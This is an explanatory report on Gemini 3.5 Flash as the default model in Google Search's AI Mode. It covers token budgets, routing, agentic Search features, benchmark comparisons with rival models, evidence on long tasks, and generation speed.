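| Input tokens | 15,000 | 11,250 |
| Thinking tokens | 1,000 | 750 |
| Answer tokens | 500 | 375 |

The input includes the question, Google's instructions to the model and all the retrieved text. If the question and instructions take 500 tokens, that leaves 1,450 tokens for the results of each search, or almost 1,100 words, which is enough for a few paragraphs from each of four or five pages. The thinking tokens include the short text of the ten searches.

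The total is 16,500 tokens, and the parent sees only 500 of them. The model processes ten input tokens for every output token, counting thinking tokens as output.

The input figure is probably the least certain. If AI Mode gave the model five whole pages for each search, at 3,000 tokens a page, the retrieved text would come to 150,000 tokens, ten times the assumed input. The thinking figure is also uncertain, since it could be close to zero at the minimal thinking level or several thousand tokens at the high one. The family's question is meant to be moderately difficult and is probably more demanding than average. A simple question, such as when a museum opens, might need one search and a two-sentence answer.

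### What routing does to the word "default"

Search can also route a question to a model other than Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only one used in the example so far. Reid said in November 2025 that Google would soon do this for paying subscribers in the United States, sending the most challenging questions in AI Mode and AI Overviews to Gemini 3 while "continuing to use faster models for simpler tasks".

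Routing can also send questions to a smaller model, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Google added to Search in July 2026. Rajan Patel, a vice president of engineering for Search, confirmed that Flash-Lite would handle only some queries. Search Engine Roundtable quoted him as saying it was "especially great at understanding user intent" in conversational questions. Patel didn't mention AI Mode by name, but that strength would suit it, so Flash-Lite probably answered some questions there.

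The default is therefore best understood as the standard setting, which doesn't guarantee that one model writes every answer. If Search hypothetically sent 60% of AI Mode questions to Flash-Lite, 35% to 3.5 Flash and 5% to a larger model, Google could still reasonably call 3.5 Flash the default, even though it would write only about a third of the answers. Google hasn't published the real shares, which could just as easily be 5%, 94% and 1%.

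Search might also divide a single question between models. For example, Flash-Lite could write the ten searches about the towns, and 3.5 Flash could write the recommendation. This would be a sensible way to save time and computing power, and it would fit Google's advertising of Flash-Lite to developers for "agentic search and document processing". However, there is no direct evidence that AI Mode works this way.

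The family would have had little chance of noticing. In the spring of 2026, the help page described a menu with the options "Fast" and "Pro", and a label like "Fast" can cover more than one model. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by mid-November, Google had also stopped showing the name of the selected model at the top of AI Mode. Patel confirmed that the change was deliberate but said Google was thinking about how to bring an indicator back. Even the old label showed which model the user had selected, not necessarily which models were used for the answer.

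### Is it the same model that developers buy?

Google hasn't disclosed whether Search runs the same version of Gemini 3.5 Flash that it sells to developers. But in May 2025, Google said that AI Mode and AI Overviews would use a "custom version" of Gemini 2.5, according to *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*, an article for search marketers. "Custom" could mean that Google trained the model further for Search, or only gave it special instructions and tools.

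Google's May 2026 announcement names Gemini 3.5 Flash without calling it custom. This is weak evidence that the versions are the same, because a product announcement might easily leave out that detail. Google must at least give the model instructions and connect it to Search. It is unclear whether Google also changes the model's parameters.

The thinking level in AI Mode is also unknown. It could differ from the default for developers, or vary from question to question. Independent testers usually measure the developers' version at a level they select, so their results are good evidence of what the model can do but weaker evidence of what it does in AI Mode.

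Google probably knows a lot more about this than it has published. Todorovic said that AI features go through the same testing as other changes to Search, in which human raters compare an experimental version with the current one side by side. Engineers may have to fix a bad pattern in the cases where the experimental version loses, even when the overall score improves. If Google followed this process in May, it has a direct comparison between 3.5 Flash and the previous default in AI Mode, but the launch announcement didn't include one.

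### Why would a search engine want a model built for agents and coding?

Query fan-out is already a small agent task, because the model has to plan searches, use a tool, read the results and keep track of several requirements until the end. Training for longer agent tasks could plausibly help it account for the toddler and the lack of a car in the family's question, even though most people wouldn't call that question agentic.

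Google also wants Search to do more than answer questions. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called search an "agent manager" in April 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's New Search Box Hands Queries To AI Agents, I/O Reveals*. *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that Reid had shared a plan, in an internal document from October, to turn Search into a "personal knowledge agent".

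In May 2026, Google announced or expanded four kinds of features that depend on these abilities. By early December it had released some of them, but mostly later or to fewer people than someone skimming the announcement would expect.

### Interfaces and simulations written on the fly

For some questions, the model writes a small program as part of the answer. Google calls this generative UI (user interface). The model first selects a layout, such as a table, a grid of images or ordinary text, then writes the code for an interactive tool if it determines that one would help. Reid's examples include a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity and a calculator that compares two mortgages.

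For the family, the model could build a table of the three towns with a slider for the longest train journey they would accept. Moving the slider might remove Town B and change the recommendation. This is more useful than a paragraph if the parents disagree about how long a toddler can sit on a train. But a 200-line program, at ten tokens a line, would use 2,000 tokens, four times as many as the whole written answer in the budget above. The budget therefore excludes generated interfaces.

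Google introduced generative UI in AI Mode in November 2025, before 3.5 Flash, using Gemini 3 Pro, a larger and slower model. In May 2026, it promised to make the feature free for everyone in Search that summer. Offering it to that many people probably required a model that could write working code quickly and fairly cheaply.

Google mostly kept this promise. It said in its back-to-school announcement that generative UI had launched globally in AI Mode in English and was beginning to reach AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2026). A search for "ph scale", for example, could return an interactive scale, and a follow-up could place citrus fruits on it. People searching in other languages had to wait longer. Sood reported that Google, when it introduced Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November, said interactive tools and other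 visual answers were coming to every language AI Mode supports.

Google didn't say at the back-to-school launch which kinds of questions would trigger a generated interface in AI Overviews, so it is hard to tell how common these interfaces are in Search. Search Engine Journal pointed out that calculator and converter websites could face more competition from them.

### Custom trackers

A custom tracker is a generated interface that the user can come back to. Google compares trackers to "mini apps" and suggests them for long projects such as planning a wedding or moving house. The model writes the tracker using technology from Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and connects it to current information. In Google's main example, a fitness tracker draws on reviews, live maps and the local weather.

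Once the family has chosen Town B, a tracker could hold a plan for each day and move the playground trip to Wednesday if rain is due on Tuesday. A tracker is harder to build than a slider that the parents use once, because it has to store their choices and still work next week with new data. A mistake in its code could also affect the plan every time the family opens the tracker, not just a single answer.

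Of the four kinds of feature, these apps have made the least visible progress so far. Google had promised them to paying subscribers in the United States first, but there is no clear sign that it had launched them by early December. It may have run a limited test that attracted little attention, but it doesn't appear to have announced a general release, even for subscribers.

### Information agents that watch the web

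An information agent keeps searching after the user closes the page. The user describes what to watch for, and the agent checks blogs, news sites, social posts and Google's live data on finance, shopping and sports. When something relevant changes, the model writes an update. The family could ask AI Mode to alert them when a room near Town B's station becomes available below a certain price.

The difficult part is deciding which changes are relevant. A new room 2 miles from the station may match the words of the request but be useless to someone pushing a stroller. Reporting every such listing is annoying, but an agent that filters too strictly may miss the only good room.

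Continuous monitoring could also use a lot of computing power. If an agent repeated the full ten-search process every 15 minutes, it would run 96 times a day and use almost 1.6 million tokens for a single alert. Google probably avoids this by using simpler software to detect changes and calling the model only when there is something to assess. Google hasn't said how often the agents check or which model they use, though Flash-Lite would be an obvious candidate for some of the work.

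In May, Google promised that Pro and Ultra subscribers would get information agents that summer. Ultra subscribers got them on 12 June, in all of AI Mode's languages and markets. According to 9to5Google (2026), users could start one by including a phrase such as "keep me updated on" or "alert me when" in a request. Robby Stein of Google said the agent would then "work around the clock", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Rolls Out Information Agents In AI Mode For A Fee* (2026).

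The June launch came early for Ultra subscribers, who paid at least $99.99 a month, compared with $19.99 for Pro. PPC Land noted that it reached only a "sliver" of AI Mode's users, most of whom don't pay. Google still planned to add Pro subscribers over the summer, but there is no clear sign that it did, so it may have missed its own deadline.

### Booking and phone calls

For bookings, the model turns a request into criteria and looks for current prices and open slots. Google's example in May was a request for a private karaoke room that serves food late, for six people on a Friday night. The family might ask for a room with a crib within half a mile of Town B's station, for seven nights in March.

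AI Mode needs more than the search index to help with restaurant reservations and other bookings, because availability can change within minutes. Google's earlier announcement *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* lists components including live web browsing from Project Mariner, Google's agent for using websites, and direct connections to partners such as OpenTable and Ticketmaster. AI Mode also uses Google Maps and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. It then links to the booking page and leaves the last step to the user, which is sensible because a mistaken hotel booking can be expensive.

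Google can also phone businesses to ask about prices and availability. It had launched an earlier version of this feature by July 2025 (Stein, 2025, *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search*). Booking and calling both predate 3.5 Flash, and Google didn't specify in May how much of either the new model would handle.

In May, Google promised to extend booking to local experiences and services, and to offer calls for categories such as home repair, beauty and pet care, for everyone in the United States over the summer. Google did add related features. In July, AI Mode became able to complete tasks in connected apps such as Instacart and Canva (Priyadarshini, 2026, *You can now link your favorite apps to AI Mode*). In late August, Google announced hotel booking and a flight price tracker (Holt, 2026, *Google brings trip-planning features to Search's AI Mode*).

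Hotel booking would help the family most, although Google didn't include it among the examples in its main Search announcement in May. It is less clear whether the wider range of local bookings and phone calls had reached everyone in the United States by December.

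## Does the model deliver "sustained frontier performance"?

Gemini 3.5 Flash was close to the frontier when Google released it in May 2026, and it came first on several tests of agent tasks. Its coding results were mixed, and most were behind those of its main rivals. There is much less evidence on whether it sustained its performance over long tasks.

Google is claiming that the model performs near the frontier and that it continues to do so on long tasks. To support the first claim, testers need to compare the model with the best rivals of the same date, on the same tasks and with similar settings. A model could write an excellent function in two minutes and still lose track of a large project after two hours, so to support the second claim, testers need to vary the length of the tasks and check whether the model's results fall faster than its rivals' do.

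Google was more careful in its launch post than in the Search announcement. It wrote that 3.5 Flash could reliably carry out multi-step work "while sustaining frontier performance", but only "under supervision". The passage was about pairing the model with the Antigravity harness, the software that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results. People using AI Mode mostly see the finished answer, so they don't supervise the model in this sense.

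### Google's table of results

Google DeepMind's model card lists 14 results. The table below compares 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with the flagship models Anthropic and OpenAI sold at the time, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. All scores are percentages except those for GDPval-AA.

| Test | What the model has to do | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
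| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete coding and system tasks by typing commands | 76.2 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 78.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix bugs and add features in existing software | 55.1 | 54.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| MCP Atlas | Carry out workflows across several connected tools | 83.6 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 75.3 |
| Toolathlon | Use a wide range of everyday apps and tools | 56.5 | – | – | 55.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard | 78.4 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
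| Finance Agent v2 | Do the research and analysis of a financial analyst | 57.9 | 43.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 |
| GDPval-AA | Produce professional work such as reports and spreadsheets | 1656 | 1314 | 1753 | 1769 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Answer questions about complex scientific charts | 84.2 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 84.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Answer university-level questions about images | 83.6 | 80.5 | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Reason about physical space, such as the layout of rooms | 33.6 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 36.2 |
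| MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | Pick the right one of eight similar passages in a long text | 77.3 | 84.9 | 59.3 | 94.8 |
| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | Do the same in a much longer text | 26.6 | 26.3 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very difficult academic questions | 40.2 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 41.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer the rule behind a grid puzzle from a few examples | 72.1 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 84.6 |

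In GDPval-AA, a judge compares two models' work on the same task, and each model's Elo rating rises or falls with its wins and losses. On the usual Elo scale, the 342-point lead over 3.1 Pro means the judge should prefer 3.5 Flash's work about 88% of the time. GPT-5.5 leads 3.5 Flash by 113 points, so the judge should prefer GPT-5.5's work about 66% of the time.

3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro in 10 of the 13 rows with scores for both. It won by only 0.3 points on MRCR at a million tokens and 0.9 on both SWE-Bench Pro and CharXiv, but by very large margins on Finance Agent and GDPval-AA. 3.1 Pro stayed ahead on academic questions, abstract puzzles and finding passages in texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

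3.5 Flash compares less favorably with other companies' models. GPT-5.5 beat it in 8 of their 13 shared rows, although the difference on OSWorld-Verified was only 0.3 points. 3.5 Flash did better against Opus 4.7, winning 8 of 12 rows, but it lost by 9 points on SWE-Bench Pro, the test in the table closest to professional programmers' work. Even Anthropic's mid-tier Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly higher GDPval-AA rating than 3.5 Flash, at 1676.

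3.5 Flash looks best at using tools and reading images, and weaker at difficult reasoning. This roughly fits I/O's emphasis on agents, but it doesn't support a general claim that the model was as capable as the best flagship models.

### Who ran the tests?

Google ran the tests behind 8 of 3.5 Flash's 14 scores, according to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the document on methods that accompanies the card. These are Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, OSWorld-Verified, CharXiv, MMMU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and both MRCR rows. The other six come from outside organizations:

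- MCP Atlas from the data company Scale AI
- Toolathlon from the test's creators at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology
- Finance Agent from the testing company Vals AI
- GDPval-AA from the testing company Artificial Analysis
- Blueprint-Bench 2 from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents
- ARC-AGI-2 from the ARC Prize organization

3.5 Flash's clearest wins over both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are on Finance Agent and MCP Atlas, which outsiders ran rather than Google. But Google chose which tests to include, and it could have picked ones that suited the model.

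The test settings also differ between models on SWE-Bench Pro. Google ran the Gemini models five times each in an internal version of Antigravity, whereas the rivals' scores are generally the ones their developers reported. A better harness can raise a model's score by several points, so 3.5 Flash's small lead over 3.1 Pro is more reliable than its larger gap behind Opus 4.7. The Terminal-Bench scores are fairly comparable because Google used the same harness for every model.

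By default, Google reported rivals at their maximum reasoning settings. For its own model, it mentions only "default sampling settings", which leaves the thinking level unclear. The default level for developers is medium, but Google's scores for GDPval-AA and ARC-AGI-2 are identical to those outside sources report for 3.5 Flash at high. At least those two results, and plausibly most of the table, therefore come from a higher thinking level than the default.

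### What independent testers found

Artificial Analysis (2026), which had access before the release, gave 3.5 Flash 55 points on its Intelligence Index at the high thinking level. The index combines tests of agent tasks, coding, science and knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash had scored 46, a large improvement for a Flash model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52. Much of the gain came from agent tasks, and some came from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge and guessing.

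However, 3.5 Flash was still behind the leaders. Mowshowitz's round-up gives the more precise scores as 55.3 for 3.5 Flash, 57.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3 for Opus 4.7 and 60.2 for GPT-5.5. 3.5 Flash therefore scored below 3.1 Pro on this broader average, even though it beat 3.1 Pro in most rows of Google's table.

Two other broad measures give similar results. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which 3.5 Flash scores 155 and 3.1 Pro 156. On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, 3.5 Flash also came slightly behind 3.1 Pro. Each difference is small enough to be noise, but together the results suggest that 3.5 Flash was about as capable as 3.1 Pro overall, with different strengths.

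3.5 Flash's best independent result came on APEX-Agents, a test of long tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It came first in Artificial Analysis' version, APEX-Agents-AA, with 47.1%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 37.7%, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. It also led the original leaderboard with 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*. The lead over GPT-5.5 is large, and Google's choice of benchmarks can't explain it because the test isn't in Google's table. However, 3.5 Flash still failed more than half of the tasks.

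3.5 Flash's results seem to depend more on the type of task than on who ran the test. It usually did well on office work with tools and worse on hard programming. Mowshowitz thought it did "a lot worse on other people's benchmarks than the ones Google lists", and some results support this. The model did poorly on CursorBench, a coding test, and was far behind both 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. But it also came third in Vals AI's ranking on real-world tasks.

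Gemini 3.5 Flash's Arena rankings were uneven. As of 24 May, it was ninth for text and tenth for web development. Within the text ranking, it was first in math but 31st in coding. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models held the top three places in both the text and web development rankings. Arena measures people's preferences, which reflect style and tone as well as correctness, so its rankings don't establish which model is the most capable. But Arena covers ordinary conversations better than the other tests discussed so far.

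Calling this "frontier performance" for agents was reasonable. For everything else, "just behind the frontier" would have been more accurate.

### Was it really Google's strongest coding model?

Google called 3.5 Flash "our strongest agentic and coding model yet". On Artificial Analysis' Coding Index, it scored 45, ten points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash follows Anthropic and OpenAI*. GPT-5.5 scored 59 and Opus 4.7 scored 53.

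The Coding Index combined Terminal-Bench Hard with SciCode, a test of programming for scientific research. Google reported that 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro by about six points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer set of tasks. Both results can be correct because the tasks and harnesses differ and only the Coding Index includes scientific programming.

The other evidence is also mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs from open-source projects, Epoch AI lists 79% for 3.5 Flash and 76% for 3.1 Pro. On DeepSWE, the test of long software projects mentioned earlier, 3.5 Flash led by a much larger margin. But on Android Bench, Google's own test of coding for Android apps, 3.5 Flash scored 63.7, below 3.1 Pro and outside the top five, according to Android Authority's *Google's Android coding tests reveal an unexpected Gemini 3.5 Flash weakness*.

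Whether Google's claim holds therefore depends on the kind of coding. 3.5 Flash was probably better than 3.1 Pro at working through a software task with tools, and worse at some specialized programming. It was behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, the Coding Index and Android Bench, so these results don't make it the best coding model of May 2026.

### Why do its ranks and scores vary so much?

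Part of the variation in rank comes from whether people count models or test results. The Batch reported that 3.5 Flash was either fifth or seventh on the Intelligence Index, depending on the reasoning levels of other models. Artificial Analysis often tests a model at several levels. If GPT-5.5 scores higher than 3.5 Flash at two of them, it takes one place above 3.5 Flash in a list of models but two in a list of test results. One more variant or new release above 3.5 Flash would move it from seventh to eighth. Qwen 3.7 Max, a Chinese model that ranked just above 3.5 Flash, came out the same week.

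Epoch AI's ranking put 3.5 Flash ninth of 188 models at its release. This is also consistent with the earlier results, because Epoch AI uses a different set of tests, and models several places apart can differ by only one or two points.

The scores on the Intelligence Index also changed because Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 in June, which gave agent tasks more weight. It replaced three tests with harder or more realistic versions: Terminal-Bench Hard became Terminal-Bench 2.1, a customer-service test moved from telecoms to banking, and GDPval-AA got a second version with longer runs. These three tests now made up half of the index. Version 4.1 also dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the best models all scored too well for it to distinguish between them.

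In July, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) put 3.5 Flash at 50. Its rivals' scores had fallen as well:

| Model | Index in May 2026 | Index version 4.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | -5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | -11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55 | 50 | -5 |

The drop from 55 to 50 therefore doesn't mean the model got worse. It was still about five points behind GPT-5.5, and it went from two points behind 3.1 Pro to four points ahead. Which Gemini model scored higher depended on how much weight the index gave to agent tasks, which is a judgment about what matters.

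After Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1 of its index on 6 August, it listed Gemini 3.6 Flash at 52, up from 50 in July. By December the index was at version 5.0.1, with nine tests, and it now gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Comparing a score from May with one from December is close to meaningless unless both come from the same version.

### Did the performance last over long tasks?

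The most direct evidence in Google's table is MRCR v2, the long-text test. In tests of this kind, the text contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal, each with a different answer. The model has to reproduce the answer to a particular request, which it can't find by keyword because all the passages match.

The model scored 77.3% on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and 26.6% at 1 million, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Google explains that the first is cumulative, so it averages in shorter, easier texts, while the second covers only texts of the full length. A score for texts of exactly 128,000 tokens would probably be lower than 77.3%, making the drop look less steep. Still, a model that gets about a quarter of the credit at 1 million tokens can't use its full context window reliably for this kind of task.

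3.1 Pro fell even further, from 84.9% to 26.3%, so this weakness wasn't new. Google gives no million-token scores for its rivals, saying the test doesn't fit into their context windows. At the shorter lengths, 3.5 Flash's 77.3% is hard to call frontier performance when GPT-5.5 scored 94.8%.

In a long task, an agent may have to take many steps, detect mistakes and change its plan, as well as handle a long context. *Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni* (Nipun Batra, 2026) notes that the model carries its reasoning from one turn into the next by default. This should help by keeping the reasons for its earlier choices available, but it also fills up the context faster.

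The Decoder reports that 3.5 Flash averaged 49 turns per task on GDPval-AA, where a turn is one round in which the model acts and gets a result. That was more than any other model tested. Opus 4.7 averaged 45 and 3.1 Pro averaged 23. 3.5 Flash was able to keep working for dozens of steps, and many of its extra turns were probably useful, since its rating was also far higher than 3.1 Pro's.

Some of these turns may have been wasted. Tenobrus, a user quoted by Mowshowitz, complained of "a huge avalanche of unnecessary tool calls" and said that the model almost never paused or asked for help when it got stuck. This is one person's early impression, but it fits the high number of turns, and such a problem would get worse as tasks got longer.

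The second version of GDPval-AA raised the limit from 100 turns to 250. The July results imply a rating of 1349 for 3.5 Flash, compared with GPT-5.5's 1531 in June. The gap between them had grown from 113 points to 182, which would raise GPT-5.5's expected share of wins from about 66% to 74%. GPT-5.5 may have made better use of the longer runs, but the new version also changed the judges and the baseline, so this is only weak evidence that 3.5 Flash fell behind on longer tasks.

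DeepSWE may be the best available test of "sustained" performance in coding, because its projects are long. Gemini 3.5 Flash did far better on it than 3.1 Pro but solved only 37% of the projects. Three months later, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about two thirds.

### What the demonstrations and missing measurements add

Google also gave examples of long tasks. In one, two agents running on 3.5 Flash coded a playable game in six hours, using the research paper on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system. In another, one agent built a game while a second played it, and the two improved it in a loop. Google's business partners described longer projects. The accounting company Xero, for example, was deploying agents for workflows that last several weeks, such as collecting suppliers' information for US tax forms.

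The examples show that the model can be part of a long project. They don't show how often it succeeds, because Google picked them and didn't report how many attempts failed. They also include no comparison with other models on the same task and harness.

Elapsed time is also a poor measure of difficulty. A workflow for tax forms may take three weeks mainly because suppliers are slow to answer emails. The agent might work only a few minutes a day, and the harness can store the project's state in between. Six hours of coding is more demanding, but if two agents share the work, each has to sustain less of it than a single agent would.

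METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has a better measure. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure doesn't show how long a model can work on its own. A model with a two-hour time horizon might finish a two-hour task in 15 minutes.

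METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of performance on long tasks, but METR doesn't appear to have published one for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google advertised for such tasks. METR added Gemini 3.1 Pro to its time horizon page in April 2026, and later updates to the page don't include a newer Gemini model. METR warns against reading much into such gaps because it has limited capacity and skips some notable releases.

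Andon Labs tests models by having them run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and handles refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run covers many millions of tokens, far more than fits in the model's context window. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

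Four days after the launch, Logan Kilpatrick of Google wrote that 3.5 Flash was on this test's frontier for cost and performance. That means no model was both cheaper and better, so a model with a modest score can qualify if every higher-scoring model costs more. Kilpatrick's text didn't include a final balance, so it doesn't show how close 3.5 Flash was to the best models. His claim suggests that the model's business didn't collapse halfway through the year, which had been a common failure in earlier versions of such tests.

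On balance, the evidence supports the claim of "sustained" performance for tasks of a few dozen steps. For projects that would take a person several days, Google had examples but had not published a success rate.

### How much do these tests resemble search?

The benchmark tasks mostly have very little in common with what people ask AI Mode. Someone asking which museum is open on Monday doesn't need a model that can repair software or operate a desktop computer. Even the question about three towns in the previous section needed only about ten searches and one written answer.

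This makes some of the model's weaknesses less important. The assumed input for that question was 15,000 tokens, well below the lengths at which MRCR scores get poor. Even the larger estimate of 150,000 tokens, for whole pages, is only slightly above the shorter MRCR range and far below 1 million. The drop in MRCR scores at 1 million tokens would matter mainly for very long conversations or for agents that collect material over weeks.

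It also makes some strengths less relevant. A lead in investment banking tasks doesn't show that the model can tell a current bus timetable from an outdated one. The tests also use the developers' version of the model, often at the high thinking level, and AI Mode may not use the same setup.

GAIA is closer to search than anything in Google's table. Its questions have short, definite answers but require several steps, often including web searches. In tests by researchers at Princeton, 3.5 Flash answered 79.2% correctly and 3.1 Pro 76.2%. On τ-bench, an airline customer-service test, 3.1 Pro scored higher, with 82.1% to 3.5 Flash's 80.8%.

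The Princeton researchers also ran the same tasks repeatedly to measure consistency, which matters in search because two people asking the same question should get the same facts. 3.5 Flash reached the same outcome slightly more consistently than 3.1 Pro on GAIA (0.84 compared with 0.83, where 1 is perfect) and clearly more consistently on τ-bench (0.86 compared with 0.79). Its resource use varied more from run to run than 3.1 Pro's on both tests. This is a good trade for users, who see only the answer, but it makes the computing power needed for each question harder for Google to predict.

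These results suggest that replacing a Pro model with 3.5 Flash would reduce quality little, if at all, on questions that need several searches. But AI Mode's previous default was Gemini 3 Flash, which isn't in the Princeton results. Google could have published a comparison of the old and new defaults on real search questions, which would be the most relevant one for AI Mode users, but it didn't.

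### Where did it stand by December 2026?

Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed the default for almost six months, and the best models improved a lot during that time. By "sustained frontier performance", Google presumably didn't mean that the model would stay at the frontier for months.

The later Flash models show this most clearly. In July, Gemini 3.6 Flash matched 3.5 Flash at 50 on the Intelligence Index. It did better on GDPval-AA and slightly worse on Humanity's Last Exam, so it was more of an efficiency update than a smarter model. The next two models improved more. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists scores of 52 for 3.6 Flash, 56 for 3.7 Flash and 59 for 3.8 Flash on the version of the index in use in September. At its low thinking level, 3.8 Flash matched 3.6 Flash at its high level.

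If 3.5 Flash was still level with 3.6 Flash on that version, then from early September the default for free users of AI Mode was about seven points behind the newest Flash model. That gap is larger than the five points between 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 in May. The newer models also improved on the kind of long work that Google had advertised. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, 3.8 Flash outperforms most larger frontier models on version 1.1 of DeepSWE.

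Much cheaper models also caught up. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that an updated DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small Chinese model, had reached 50 on the index by August, the score 3.5 Flash had in July.

The improvement from 3.5 Flash to its replacement, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, is harder to judge. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Hydrogen as a fast, cost-efficient model for reliable agent workflows and everyday tasks, which would also have described 3.5 Flash. Hydrogen is very likely more capable, given how much the Flash models had improved by September. But measuring the gain would require running both models on the same version of a test, and the Intelligence Index scores from May and July don't provide that comparison.

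Epoch AI's index compares 3.5 Flash more directly with the whole field. By late November 2026, the model had dropped from 9th place to 44th of 242, tied with eight others. Its score was still 155, 18 points below the best model's 173. For scale, 3.5 Flash scored two points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153 in November 2025. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, 3.5 Flash solved 27% of the problems and the best model solved all of them.

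The standard for long tasks has risen too. AA-Briefcase, a test in the current Intelligence Index, allows up to 500 turns per task, five times the limit on GDPval-AA when 3.5 Flash came out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

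By December 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash was capable but well behind the frontier. The difference may be hard to notice on most ordinary search questions, because answering them depends more on accurate sources than on research-level math. It would matter more for information agents and custom trackers, which have to keep working correctly without supervision.

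## How fast is the model, and where does its speed come from?

Gemini 3.5 Flash generated about 280 tokens per second when Google released it in May 2026, roughly four times as many as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Later measurements were mostly closer to 200. The model could still be slow to start answering at higher thinking levels, because it first wrote thousands of tokens that the user never saw.

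Google hasn't explained how it made the model this fast. The mixture-of-experts design is one cause, and there are probably others Google hasn't confirmed.

### What did Google claim?

In its launch post, Google claimed that 3.5 Flash was "4 times faster than other frontier models" in output tokens per second. Pichai (2026) repeated the claim in *I/O 2026*, the edited text of his keynote. Google didn't name the other models or give a speed in either text. *Model Drop* attributes a figure of about 289 tokens per second to the keynote, and Times of AI traces the same figure to tests by Artificial Analysis on 13 May, six days before the launch.

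| Model | Tokens per second, 13 May | How many times faster 3.5 Flash was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 289 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 135 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 4.3 |

"Four times" is roughly right for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but 3.5 Flash ran only a little over twice as fast as Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ratio also varies with the day of measurement. *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a review by the developer-tools company Appwrite, quotes Artificial Analysis figures of 278 tokens per second for 3.5 Flash and 50 for Opus 4.7, which would put the ratio at 5.6.

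Pichai also announced a "more optimized version" that was 12 times faster than other frontier models. Google claimed its quality was equivalent, according to The Next Web (2026). If the other models ran at about 70 tokens per second, this version would reach about 840, three times the speed of the standard 3.5 Flash. Google offered it to Antigravity users but didn't say AI Mode would use it, so the 12-times figure may not apply to Search.

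### Why were later measurements lower?

Artificial Analysis reported over 280 tokens per second at launch, about 70% faster than Gemini 3 Flash. Within weeks, the published figures were much lower. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash vs Grok 4.3* are undated, but both use versions of the Intelligence Index that date them to August or later.

| When | Tokens per second | Source |
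| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 May, before release | 289 | Times of AI |
| 19 May | Over 280 | Artificial Analysis |
| Late May or soon after | 204 | *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* |
| August or later | 187 | Artificial Analysis, Qwen comparison |
| Later still | 219 | Artificial Analysis, Grok comparison |

My best reading of the numbers would be too strong a basis for blaming any one cause, but load is the obvious suspect.

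On 13 May the public couldn't use the model yet, so its servers were probably fairly quiet. After the launch, they had to handle developers' requests from around the world. A chip can process many users' requests together in a batch, but each user then typically waits longer for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a series on inference benchmarks. Google could therefore have slowed the model down without changing it, by processing more users' requests at once on each chip.

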